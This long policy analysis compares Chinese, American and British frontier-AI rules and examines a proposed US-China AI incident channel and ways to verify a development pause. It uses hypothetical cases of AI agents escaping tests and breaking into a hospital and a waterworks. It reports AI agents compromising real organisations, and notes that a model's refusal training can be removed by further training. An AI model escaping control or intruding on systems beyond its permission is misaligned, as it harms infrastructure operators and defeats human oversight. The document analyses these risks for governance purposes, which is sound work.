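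The American federal government mostly relies on companies to volunteer, although it used export controls to suspend Fable and Mythos in June 2026. An executive order that month told agencies to develop a way to test how well the strongest models can hack. The White House completed a voluntary framework in August. According to United Daily News' *白宮敲定AI框架* (2026), it lets the government access a model up to 30 days before release, under rules on secrecy and intellectual property. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to write the tests, which are classified.

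The threshold that decides which models the order covers is classified too, and officials would not publish the framework itself, as World Journal's *白宮閉門會議敲定「AI監督框架」全球關注* (2026) reported. This secrecy is a bigger obstacle to a common standard than the voluntary approach, because China cannot adopt an American threshold it is not allowed to read.

In September, Washington added further voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six American companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. State law goes further in places. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The largest must also publish their safety plans. Congress has been discussing compulsory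 audits, "kill switches" and a ban on developing superintelligence, according to OhmyNews. One bill, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, but no major bill on frontier AI had become law by early December.

Britain has the least AI law, though its testers are perhaps the best. AISI tests models with the developers' permission. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government is still planning that legislation. Anthropic therefore broke no British rule when it did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

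| | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Offering generative AI to the public on the mainland | Federal: usually nothing. California: training a very large model | Nothing specific to frontier models |
| Who inspects | Government regulators | Federal agencies, and soon private auditors, where companies agree | AISI, where companies agree |
| What developers disclose | Keyword lists and test data; training data on inspection | Early access to the model. In California, incident reports and safety plans | Access to the model |

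### One open-weight model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model called Heron, which is unusually good at finding weak points in software. The company publishes the weights for anyone to download and also runs a Heron chatbot in China.

The chatbot has to meet the Chinese standards, but Zhao says publishing the weights may not count as providing a service to the public, so it could fall outside the binding rules. Even if the rules applied, some of the protections that the standards require would stay in China, because software around the model monitors users' prompts and filters the answers. The published weights would include Heron's training to refuse certain requests, but a user can remove it with further training.

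AI Safety in China reports that two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin, have proposed excusing open-source developers from some duties, such as registration, if they publish risk assessments, build in safeguards against misuse and fix reported faults. Developers that make money from their models might not qualify, which could exclude the imaginary company in Hangzhou. Its engineers would also struggle to fix copies that other people had already downloaded.

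A startup in Texas now downloads Heron and builds a coding agent with it. The American early-access arrangement does not help, because it depends on the developer offering its model for testing before release, and a Chinese company has little reason to do that. CAISI can still download Heron and test it after release, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. California's law might apply to the company in Hangzhou if Heron is large enough, but the state would struggle to enforce it. Most of the law's duties would not apply to the startup, because it did not train Heron.

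Britain's AISI can test Heron without permission, as it tested Kimi K3. If it found Heron dangerous, it could warn people but could not order the company to withdraw the model. Such an order would achieve little once thousands of copies existed.

Then the startup's agent escapes and breaks into a British hospital's computers. The hospital would probably have to report the loss of patient data under ordinary privacy law. But the report would describe a data breach, and nobody would have a clear duty to tell the developer in Hangzhou, or the Chinese government, what Heron had done.

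None of the three regimes reliably applies when a foreign developer releases open weights, so this failure comes from a gap they share rather than from their differences. Copying each other's current rules would close only part of that gap. If the United States adopted the Chinese approach, the startup would have to test its product before offering it to the public, but Heron itself would still be available to everyone else.

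Regulatory differences do matter for companies that want to sell the same AI service in several countries. Zhang Rui (2026), in Yicai's *中美AI合作有何新空间*, points out that a company facing separate Chinese and American tests has to pay for both. Zhang suggests using international standards bodies to make some test methods compatible, starting with less political subjects such as watermarks and privacy. This would save companies money, but it would not at first cover the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, which are more political. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their models in China, so they do not currently pay for the duplicate product tests that a shared test would replace.

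### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. Chinese has one word for both, 安全 (*anquan*). TC260 translates it as "Safety" in its framework's title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in its own name. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the two names have the same literal translation in Chinese.

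The word also covers the security of the state and of Communist Party rule. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, put "political security" first when he listed six AI risks in September 2026, according to Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Newsweek report. He worried that hostile forces could use AI models outside Chinese control to spread harmful messages. He also listed attacks on infrastructure, foreign spying and restrictions on technology exports.

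According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 similarly treats supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI. The framework's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

If the United States and China promised each other to "reduce AI safety risks", they could end up quarrelling over what that meant even if both acted in good faith. Chinese officials could sincerely argue that Washington broke the promise whenever it tightened its chip controls. American officials might find that the agreement seemed to commit them to act against chatbots that criticise the Communist Party.

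Negotiators can avoid the problem in a short text. The passages on AI that the two governments published in September 2026 refer to "risks and benefits" and to "incidents", and the Chinese version also avoids *anquan*. A technical standard could not be so vague, because it would have to specify which risks a developer must test for. If China insisted on including political content, the American and British governments would almost certainly refuse. The obvious solution is to leave the general word undefined and list specific events, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission.

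English speakers don't always separate "safety" from "security" either. AISI has "Security" in its name but also studies whether models might escape human control, which most researchers would call a safety problem.

### Who would negotiate a standard?

China launched its counterpart to AISI and CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Its main finding is that CnAISDA exists chiefly to represent China in conversations with other countries. CnAISDA also advises the Chinese government, but it showed few signs of taking on other domestic work, such as testing models.

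CnAISDA's Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety. "Network" describes the structure better than "association" does, because CnAISDA connects institutions that already existed, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little previous connection with AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry.

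Some of the members do test models. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, written before CnAISDA appeared, named the government think tank CAICT as the most promising partner for evaluations. CAICT's testing platform covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". The Shanghai laboratory has tests for whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which is closer to AISI's work. A British official who wanted to discuss tests, standards and diplomacy might therefore need to meet three or four Chinese organisations.

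| | CnAISDA | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Network with an unclear link to the government | Part of the US Commerce Department | Part of the UK technology department |
| Tests frontier models | Not itself, though some members do | Yes | Yes |
| Can force a developer to submit a model | No sign that it can | No | No |
| Main role abroad | Representing China | Technical work with other institutes | Technical work with other institutes |

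Singer and colleagues found it credible that the government supports CnAISDA, but could not establish the exact relationship. On that basis, CnAISDA could probably arrange for its members to attend a technical meeting or compare test results. It could also take a foreign proposal to people with influence, since its experts include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Nothing suggests that it could promise that Moonshot would submit its next model for testing, or that the Cyberspace Administration would rewrite a standard. A foreign government would have to get such promises from the ministries.

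CAISI could not promise much more. It is a government body, but the Treasury leads the talks with China, and United Daily News did not name CAISI among the three agencies writing the classified tests. OpenAI publicly urged the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI experts at the centre of that work, which suggests they were not there already. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that help govern frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models. It finds that China, too, "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

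This is a real barrier, but unlike most of the others, it could be removed without either side losing an advantage. Each government could name one body to handle technical talks and give it written instructions. Neither had clearly done so by the middle of 2026, which suggests that common tests were not a high priority for either government.

### Who signed what

China has stayed out of some Western agreements on AI, and the United States and Britain have stayed out of some that China supports. But the three have also approved several of the same texts.

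| Text or organisation | Date | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led UN resolution on safe AI | March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese-led UN resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | No | No | Yes |
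| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| G20's Carolina Principles | September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul statement came closest to a common standard. The ministers who signed it agreed to work on thresholds, the levels at which a model's abilities would create severe risks unless those risks were reduced. China took part in the summit but did not sign. However, the Chinese company Zhipu signed a separate set of company commitments there that also required it to define thresholds, so Chinese regulation evidently did not prevent a Chinese company from accepting the idea.

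The Paris statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and much less about catastrophic risks. The United States and Britain rejected it for reasons that had little to do with China's rules. US Vice President JD Vance used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation, while Britain's complaint was about national security and global governance.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The American one encouraged countries to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. The Chinese one concerned capacity-building, or helping poorer countries to develop and use AI. The United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolution, so each government can accept a text that the other has drafted. But the resolutions are not binding and leave out military AI.

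China's absence from the network of safety institutes matters more than a missing signature because governments use the network to compare their testing methods. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In an early exercise, several institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results, which they could only have learned by running the tests together.

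A Chinese institute could have joined such an exercise without seeing any company's secrets, because the model was public. China had no official counterpart to send to the first meeting, but that obstacle was removed three months later, when CnAISDA was created. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as evidence that Beijing is willing to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers. The network's members have not brought CnAISDA in.

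China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. In a remark clearly aimed at American export controls, Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

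The new organisation does not replace the United Nations in Chinese policy. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official who has led the Chinese side of the talks with Britain, called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and wanted "equal decision-making" for all countries (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, sums up China's position as a demand for an equal seat when countries set AI standards.

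Li Yan (2026), in HK01's *中美AI博弈*, asks countries not to divide technical and safety standards into rival camps. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. That request is hard to reconcile with Trump's rejection of any global scheme, or with the network of institutes, whose members began writing test methods before China had a seat. The advice is good, but each side has already formed a group without the other.

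So far, the rival forums have not prevented bilateral agreements. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel outside these forums, two months after the World AI Cooperation Organization began work. The greater danger is that the institutes in the Western network and those in China will continue to develop separate test methods for several more years. Each side would then have its own data, habits and preferred experts, and would find the other's results harder to accept.

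### Would a shared vocabulary be enough?

Chen Changhua (2026) argues in Caixin's *中美建立AI对话机制意义深远* that neither country will slow down, however worried it becomes, unless the two agree on how to regulate AI. If so, regulation is a central problem. In a ranking Chen cites, 16 of the 27 most capable language models were American and nine were Chinese, so a rule that bound only one country would not cover many strong models.

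Rivalry also helps to create the difference in rules. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump has claimed stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. His adviser David Sacks opposed a joint slowdown because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Neither man objected to the content of Chinese law. If fear of China keeps American rules weak, better legal drafting would not remove the difference.

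Liu Chong, who directs a research centre at CICIR, thinks the governments can start with much less. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, describes the proposal that Liu made a few days after the Washington summit. The two countries would not need to adopt the same industrial policies or share technology and model parameters. They would first agree on terms and criteria that officials, companies and researchers in both countries could understand. Liu gave three examples of what these should settle:

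- how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous;
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident;
- when rising risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training.

Liu doubts that governments can draw fixed "red lines" while the technology changes so fast, and would rather adjust the response as the risk changes. Chinese and Western scientists, by contrast, proposed red lines in Beijing in 2024. Liu's approach is more flexible, but it also gives a government more room to decide that a worrying result does not yet require action.

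The proposal goes beyond shared definitions. Two governments can define an incident without changing their laws, but agreeing when a developer should stop training is a policy decision, and it would mean little unless somebody could enforce it. No American or British agency has a general power to do so, and Framework 3.0 is only guidance. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because most of their best models are closed. That is a fair point about transparency, but the leader in the race would have to reveal more than the follower.

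Chinese and American experts have already spent years working on shared terms. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had met 14 times by June 2026, and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Their ninth meeting, in Munich, took up the first six terms for a glossary, including "autonomy", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared what agencies in each country had officially published instead of looking for a shared definition.

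Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise was also about "understanding why we define things differently". This helps avoid the kind of misunderstanding that *anquan* can cause, but officials still have to decide to resolve the disagreements that scholars clarify. The first glossary appeared almost five years after the talks began, and the two governments still lacked a ready definition of an AI incident in September 2026. They did not even settle on the same name for the technology.

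Borrowing an existing list would be quicker. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposes the categories in the International AI Safety Report, which Tsinghua CISS gives as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Experts nominated by both countries worked on the first edition, so the list does not belong to either side. However, the United States declined to sign the 2026 edition. Limiting misuse to non-state actors also makes that category easier to agree on but less useful, because it leaves out cyberattacks by governments, which American, British and Chinese officials all fear.

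Zheng Youde (2026), in Yicai's *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, agrees with Liu that countries can cooperate without having the same system of rules. Zheng thinks the Americans could learn from China's experience with registering models and labelling AI content, and China from American work on testing and controlling frontier models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also want renewed talks to build a common understanding before negotiating specific outcomes.

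Liu is right about the order in which to proceed, because governments with different laws can still agree on what happened when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer. The September agreement shows that they can at least promise to discuss such incidents. Chen is right that a slowdown would require comparable rules in both countries. Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the talks take up an intermediate subject, the duties developers must meet before they release a system. The two governments could compare these duties without making them identical, although the classified American tests would limit what Washington could show.

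Even a modest agreement on definitions would need some domestic law to support it. Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could the governments agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the Heron case, the hospital break-in would count as an AI incident under a shared definition, but the definition would not require the startup in Texas or the developer in Hangzhou to report it.

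## Could an incident channel or a checked agreement work without trust?

An incident channel could work between governments that distrust each other if its messages contained evidence the recipient could check. A checked limit on AI development would require much more, including foreign inspectors in data centres. Researchers have worked out how to do some of the checking, but neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to let inspectors in.

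### An American agent in a Chinese waterworks

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a Friday afternoon, when it is early Saturday morning in China. A mistake in the set-up lets the agent reach the internet, and it breaks into the control network of a waterworks in Chengdu, though nobody ordered it to.

A waterworks attacked by an AI model may notice before the company that developed the model does. In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations, and Anthropic discovered the breaches only later, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

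Engineers in Chengdu trace the commands to rented servers in the United States. An American intelligence agency, a criminal or an escaped AI agent could have used those servers. The company's logs would show which one did, but no federal law requires the company to report the escape to Washington, and California's 15-day reporting deadline would be far too long.

If the company does tell Washington, officials there have to decide whether to call Beijing. Calling would mean admitting that an American system had attacked Chinese infrastructure. It might also draw attention to a weakness that American waterworks share. Staying silent is safer only if Beijing never finds out where the agent came from. Chinese officials would also have reason to hesitate before calling, since asking about the intrusion would show that they had detected it and perhaps how.

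Someone also has to answer when one country calls about an incident. Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry expects to handle follow-up work through the trade talks, so the call might reach a trade official who then has to contact an engineer. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* provisionally recommends a dedicated line to technically capable officials whom the other side can reach quickly.

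A useful message would give the time of the escape, the servers the agent was using, a way to recognise and block it, and the steps the company had taken to stop it. Washington would not have to send the model's weights or explain how the company trained it. The hardest decision would be whether to describe how the agent broke in. Chengdu would need that information to repair its network, but Chinese hackers could use the same method elsewhere.

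### Would Beijing believe the message?

A government that had attacked the waterworks on purpose could also call and say it was an accident, but a call could still be worth making. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects Washington to call after 80 per cent of accidents, and to call with a false story after 40 per cent of attacks. By Bayes' rule, a call raises the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent.

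Now suppose every call must include logs that Chinese engineers can compare with their own records. Forging the logs would be difficult, so Beijing expects a false call after only 5 per cent of attacks.

| Type of message | Washington calls after an accident | Washington calls after an attack | Probability of an accident if it calls | Probability of an accident if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
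| Explanation only | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Explanation with logs | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |

The logs provide most of the evidence that an incident was an accident, and Beijing can use them without thinking well of Washington. They would help even if American officials were often too nervous to send them. If Washington sent logs after only 30 per cent of accidents, receiving them would still raise the probability that the incident was an accident to 86 per cent.

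Washington could also announce the minute at which it would shut the agent down. If the intrusion stopped at that minute, Chinese engineers would have good evidence that the caller controlled the agent and wanted the attack to end. A real attacker would have to give up the attack to send the same signal.

The last column shows a danger of having a channel. Without one, Beijing learns nothing from silence, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Once Beijing expects a call, it takes silence as a sign of guilt, even if the American government is silent only because the company has not told it about the escape.

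The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a requirement for human control over consequential cyberattacks among current proposals. Such a rule might prevent some attacks, but engineers in Chengdu investigating an intrusion could not tell from it whether a human had approved the attack.

### What the September agreement leaves open

Trump and Xi agreed in September to create the incident channel but published almost nothing about how it would work. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

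The waterworks case raises further questions:

- how soon a government must send a warning after it learns of an incident;
- whether the other government must reply;
- what evidence a warning should contain;
- whether incidents involving military AI go through this channel or through the armed forces' own lines;
- what AI companies must tell their governments, and how quickly.

Reporting by companies matters most, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escape that the developer has not disclosed. The Straits Times also identified the private sector's absence as a gap in the American proposal.

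Britain is not part of the channel and has not announced a similar one with China. If a Chinese model escaped from one of AISI's tests and attacked a network in China, British officials would have to work through embassies or ask Washington to pass on a message.

### Lines that nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow diplomacy was. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a messenger to collect its telegrams during the crisis.

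The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and now also have a Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces. US officials tried the leaders' hotline after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 but failed to get through. An answered call might not have helped much, because many people in China never believed Washington's explanation that it had picked the wrong building by mistake.

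In later crises, Chinese officials refused contact. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, the two militaries' regular meetings on safety at sea stopped until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue. Christian Ruhl's "Beijing is unavailable to take your call" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) is about the hotline's failures.

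These refusals suggest that better equipment would not be enough, because Beijing has withdrawn contact when angry. It could do the same with the AI channel, especially while trade negotiators run the dialogue. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Supporters of a channel can reply that an AI incident would give Beijing a stronger reason to listen. When the Americans shot down the balloon, China already knew who had done it and had little to learn from talking to Austin. Chinese engineers trying to remove an AI agent from a waterworks' systems would want the address of the servers it was running on. Washington could also send the information in writing, as the 1963 hotline did by teleprinter, so it would arrive even if nobody answered the phone.

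Practice would help too. Lawfare argues that an AI hotline, or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines, could get both sides into the habit of using such lines. The American and Chinese armed forces are already getting some practice. They held a crisis communication meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

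The case for the channel is therefore fairly strong, even though it won't work every time. A warning that Chinese officials only partly believe is more useful than no warning. The waterworks would also be safer if the two governments had already exchanged a few routine messages about minor incidents, because Chinese engineers would know what a genuine American log looks like.

### Finding the computers

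An incident channel is for dealing with accidents after they happen. A limit on AI development would be meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, and each government would want proof that the other was not building one in secret.

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a company could keep using R1 but could not train another model on that scale.

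The draft would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

Inspectors would have to find everything larger than that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) groups the methods in eight proposals for international AI agreements by task: finding hidden chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. It concludes that as the limit falls, finding hidden chips would be the first task to become impossible.

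Satellite images reveal large sites mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs a cooling plant that looks much too big for the building, while smaller sites look ordinary. The last column below applies the same assumption about chip speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
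|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | An unusually large cooling plant | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 4 months |

Enforcing the draft agreement would therefore require finding sites much smaller than satellites can reliably detect. Satellites would probably miss a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, but such a site could break the ban in under two weeks.

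The 10,000 figure is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single open study, in which a classifier spotted every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a government tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

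Sales records can help account for chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to make them. But China also makes its own AI chips, so American monitors would need access to Chinese factories. Beijing, which claims Taiwan, would need reliable information from a Taiwanese company.

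Koopmanschap and Barten assumed that somebody carries out the three tasks properly. They left out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and they did not model how the United States and China would check each other. This is a large omission for an agreement between rivals. If Chinese officials monitored Chinese data centres, Washington would still have to find out whether they were doing it honestly.

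### Checking the chips and the researchers

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. They could measure a site's electricity use and network traffic, watch it with tamper-proof cameras, or repeat part of a calculation the owner had declared and see whether the result matched. Chips could eventually report on their own use. If the inspectors still had doubts, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten think these methods together would be technically sufficient, although some need more development.

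Research is harder to check than training because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A team with that many chips would be under the draft agreement's limit of 16.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce research restrictions, five of which are not verification in the usual sense. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, as American financial regulators do, and asylum for their families. A Chinese or American scientist who exposed a secret state project would still take an enormous risk.

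One of Scher's methods would work even if inspectors missed the secret laboratory. Inspectors would review the code for large training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. This would stop a team from using the big data centres to exploit a secret discovery. The method would fail if the team also had a large secret data centre, which Scher calls the most difficult challenge.

Checking an agreement will get harder as AI takes over more of the research. A secret project now needs both chips and rare human experts, who talk to colleagues and may come to regret the work. Scher expects a project run by AI systems to need only the chips.

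### Gan's model of a pause

Even good inspections have to find cheating in time for the other country to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses game theory to estimate how long a pause in AI development could last under that condition. In its model, one country is six months ahead of the other. They decide whether to agree to a pause and pay for monitoring, and then each either keeps to the pause or secretly continues development. If monitors catch one country cheating in time, the other can restart its own programme.

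Gan gives the outcomes these values:

| | Follower pauses | Follower continues |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader continues | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The values combine the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the benefits of controlling powerful AI and the costs of development. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if neither gets ahead. A mutual pause has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and costs each country 0.2, so it is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. A race has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe and costs each 0.8, so it is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each country is tempted to cheat on a pause.

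Monitoring can remove the temptation. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitors would detect a cheat, and let *w* be the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The probability of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat whom nobody catches gets 3.2, while one who is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

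This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. In Gan's model, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, while a pause raises it by 1.5 compared with a race. Neither country will therefore accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 detections a month. Cooperation is possible only if *w*, the time to respond, is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

That time gets shorter during the pause. The countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power to reach the same target. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower would then need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two years. The catch-up time falls below the required 6.9 months at month 18.9, when monitoring strict enough to deter cheating becomes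 too expensive for the countries to accept.

| Change to Gan's baseline | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
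| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

In Gan's model, matched safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This makes the pause more valuable, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay for more monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring lets them buy twice as much. In that case the 31.8-month limit comes from the length of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8 a cheating follower could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so Gan's game no longer applies.

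The last row is a problem for the United States and China because the more evenly matched they are, the less time each has to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, slowing either the follower's research or the spread of the leader's methods by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Chip controls and tighter security against distillation could therefore make a pause easier to enforce, but Beijing objects to chip controls and rejects American complaints about distillation.

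The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the price of monitoring for illustration. He writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. He also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, that both governments can see the monitors' findings, and that a timely restart fully repairs the damage. In the main example, there are always 12 months in which to catch the leader if it cheats. If the leader's window shrinks too, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

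Gan's standard for success is also weaker than most governments would want. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheat has a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed. Cutting that share to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require a detection rate of about 0.19 a month, roughly three and a half times the rate the countries would pay for. An American president could hardly tell Congress that an agreement was verifiable if two out of three secret programmes would succeed.

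The reasoning behind the time limit is more reliable than the specific dates. As long as chips keep accumulating, an agreement that is safe in its first year may not be safe in its third, even if nobody has cheated. Negotiators could respond by limiting growth in the number of chips as well as their use, or by requiring faster inspections each year.

### Who would let the inspectors in?

Gan counts the resources that monitoring would use but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. In his example, cooperation is impossible from the first day if the cost of monitoring rises by about three quarters. If either government considered exposing its secrets as harmful as that increase, it would refuse the agreement. This seems likely, given how much inspectors could see inside a frontier data centre. Automated checks that report only violations would reveal less, but each government would then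 have to trust the software.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will to do so does not exist. Their plan would also end the American lead in AI. Bessent, who had just attended the Shenzhen summit, described that lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

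Nuclear arms control gives little reason for optimism at the moment. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 (The Korea Times, *Scrap nukes before our luck runs out*, 2026). Those governments had decades of experience inspecting each other's missiles and bombers, which are much easier to count than calculations. Even strong inspection rights can go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

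Some checks don't require inspectors. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have let each side monitor the other by satellite and have banned interference with that monitoring. Washington and Beijing could exchange lists of their data centres above 10 megawatts and compare them with satellite images. Each would learn roughly how much computing power the other had in large sites, but not how it was using the chips.
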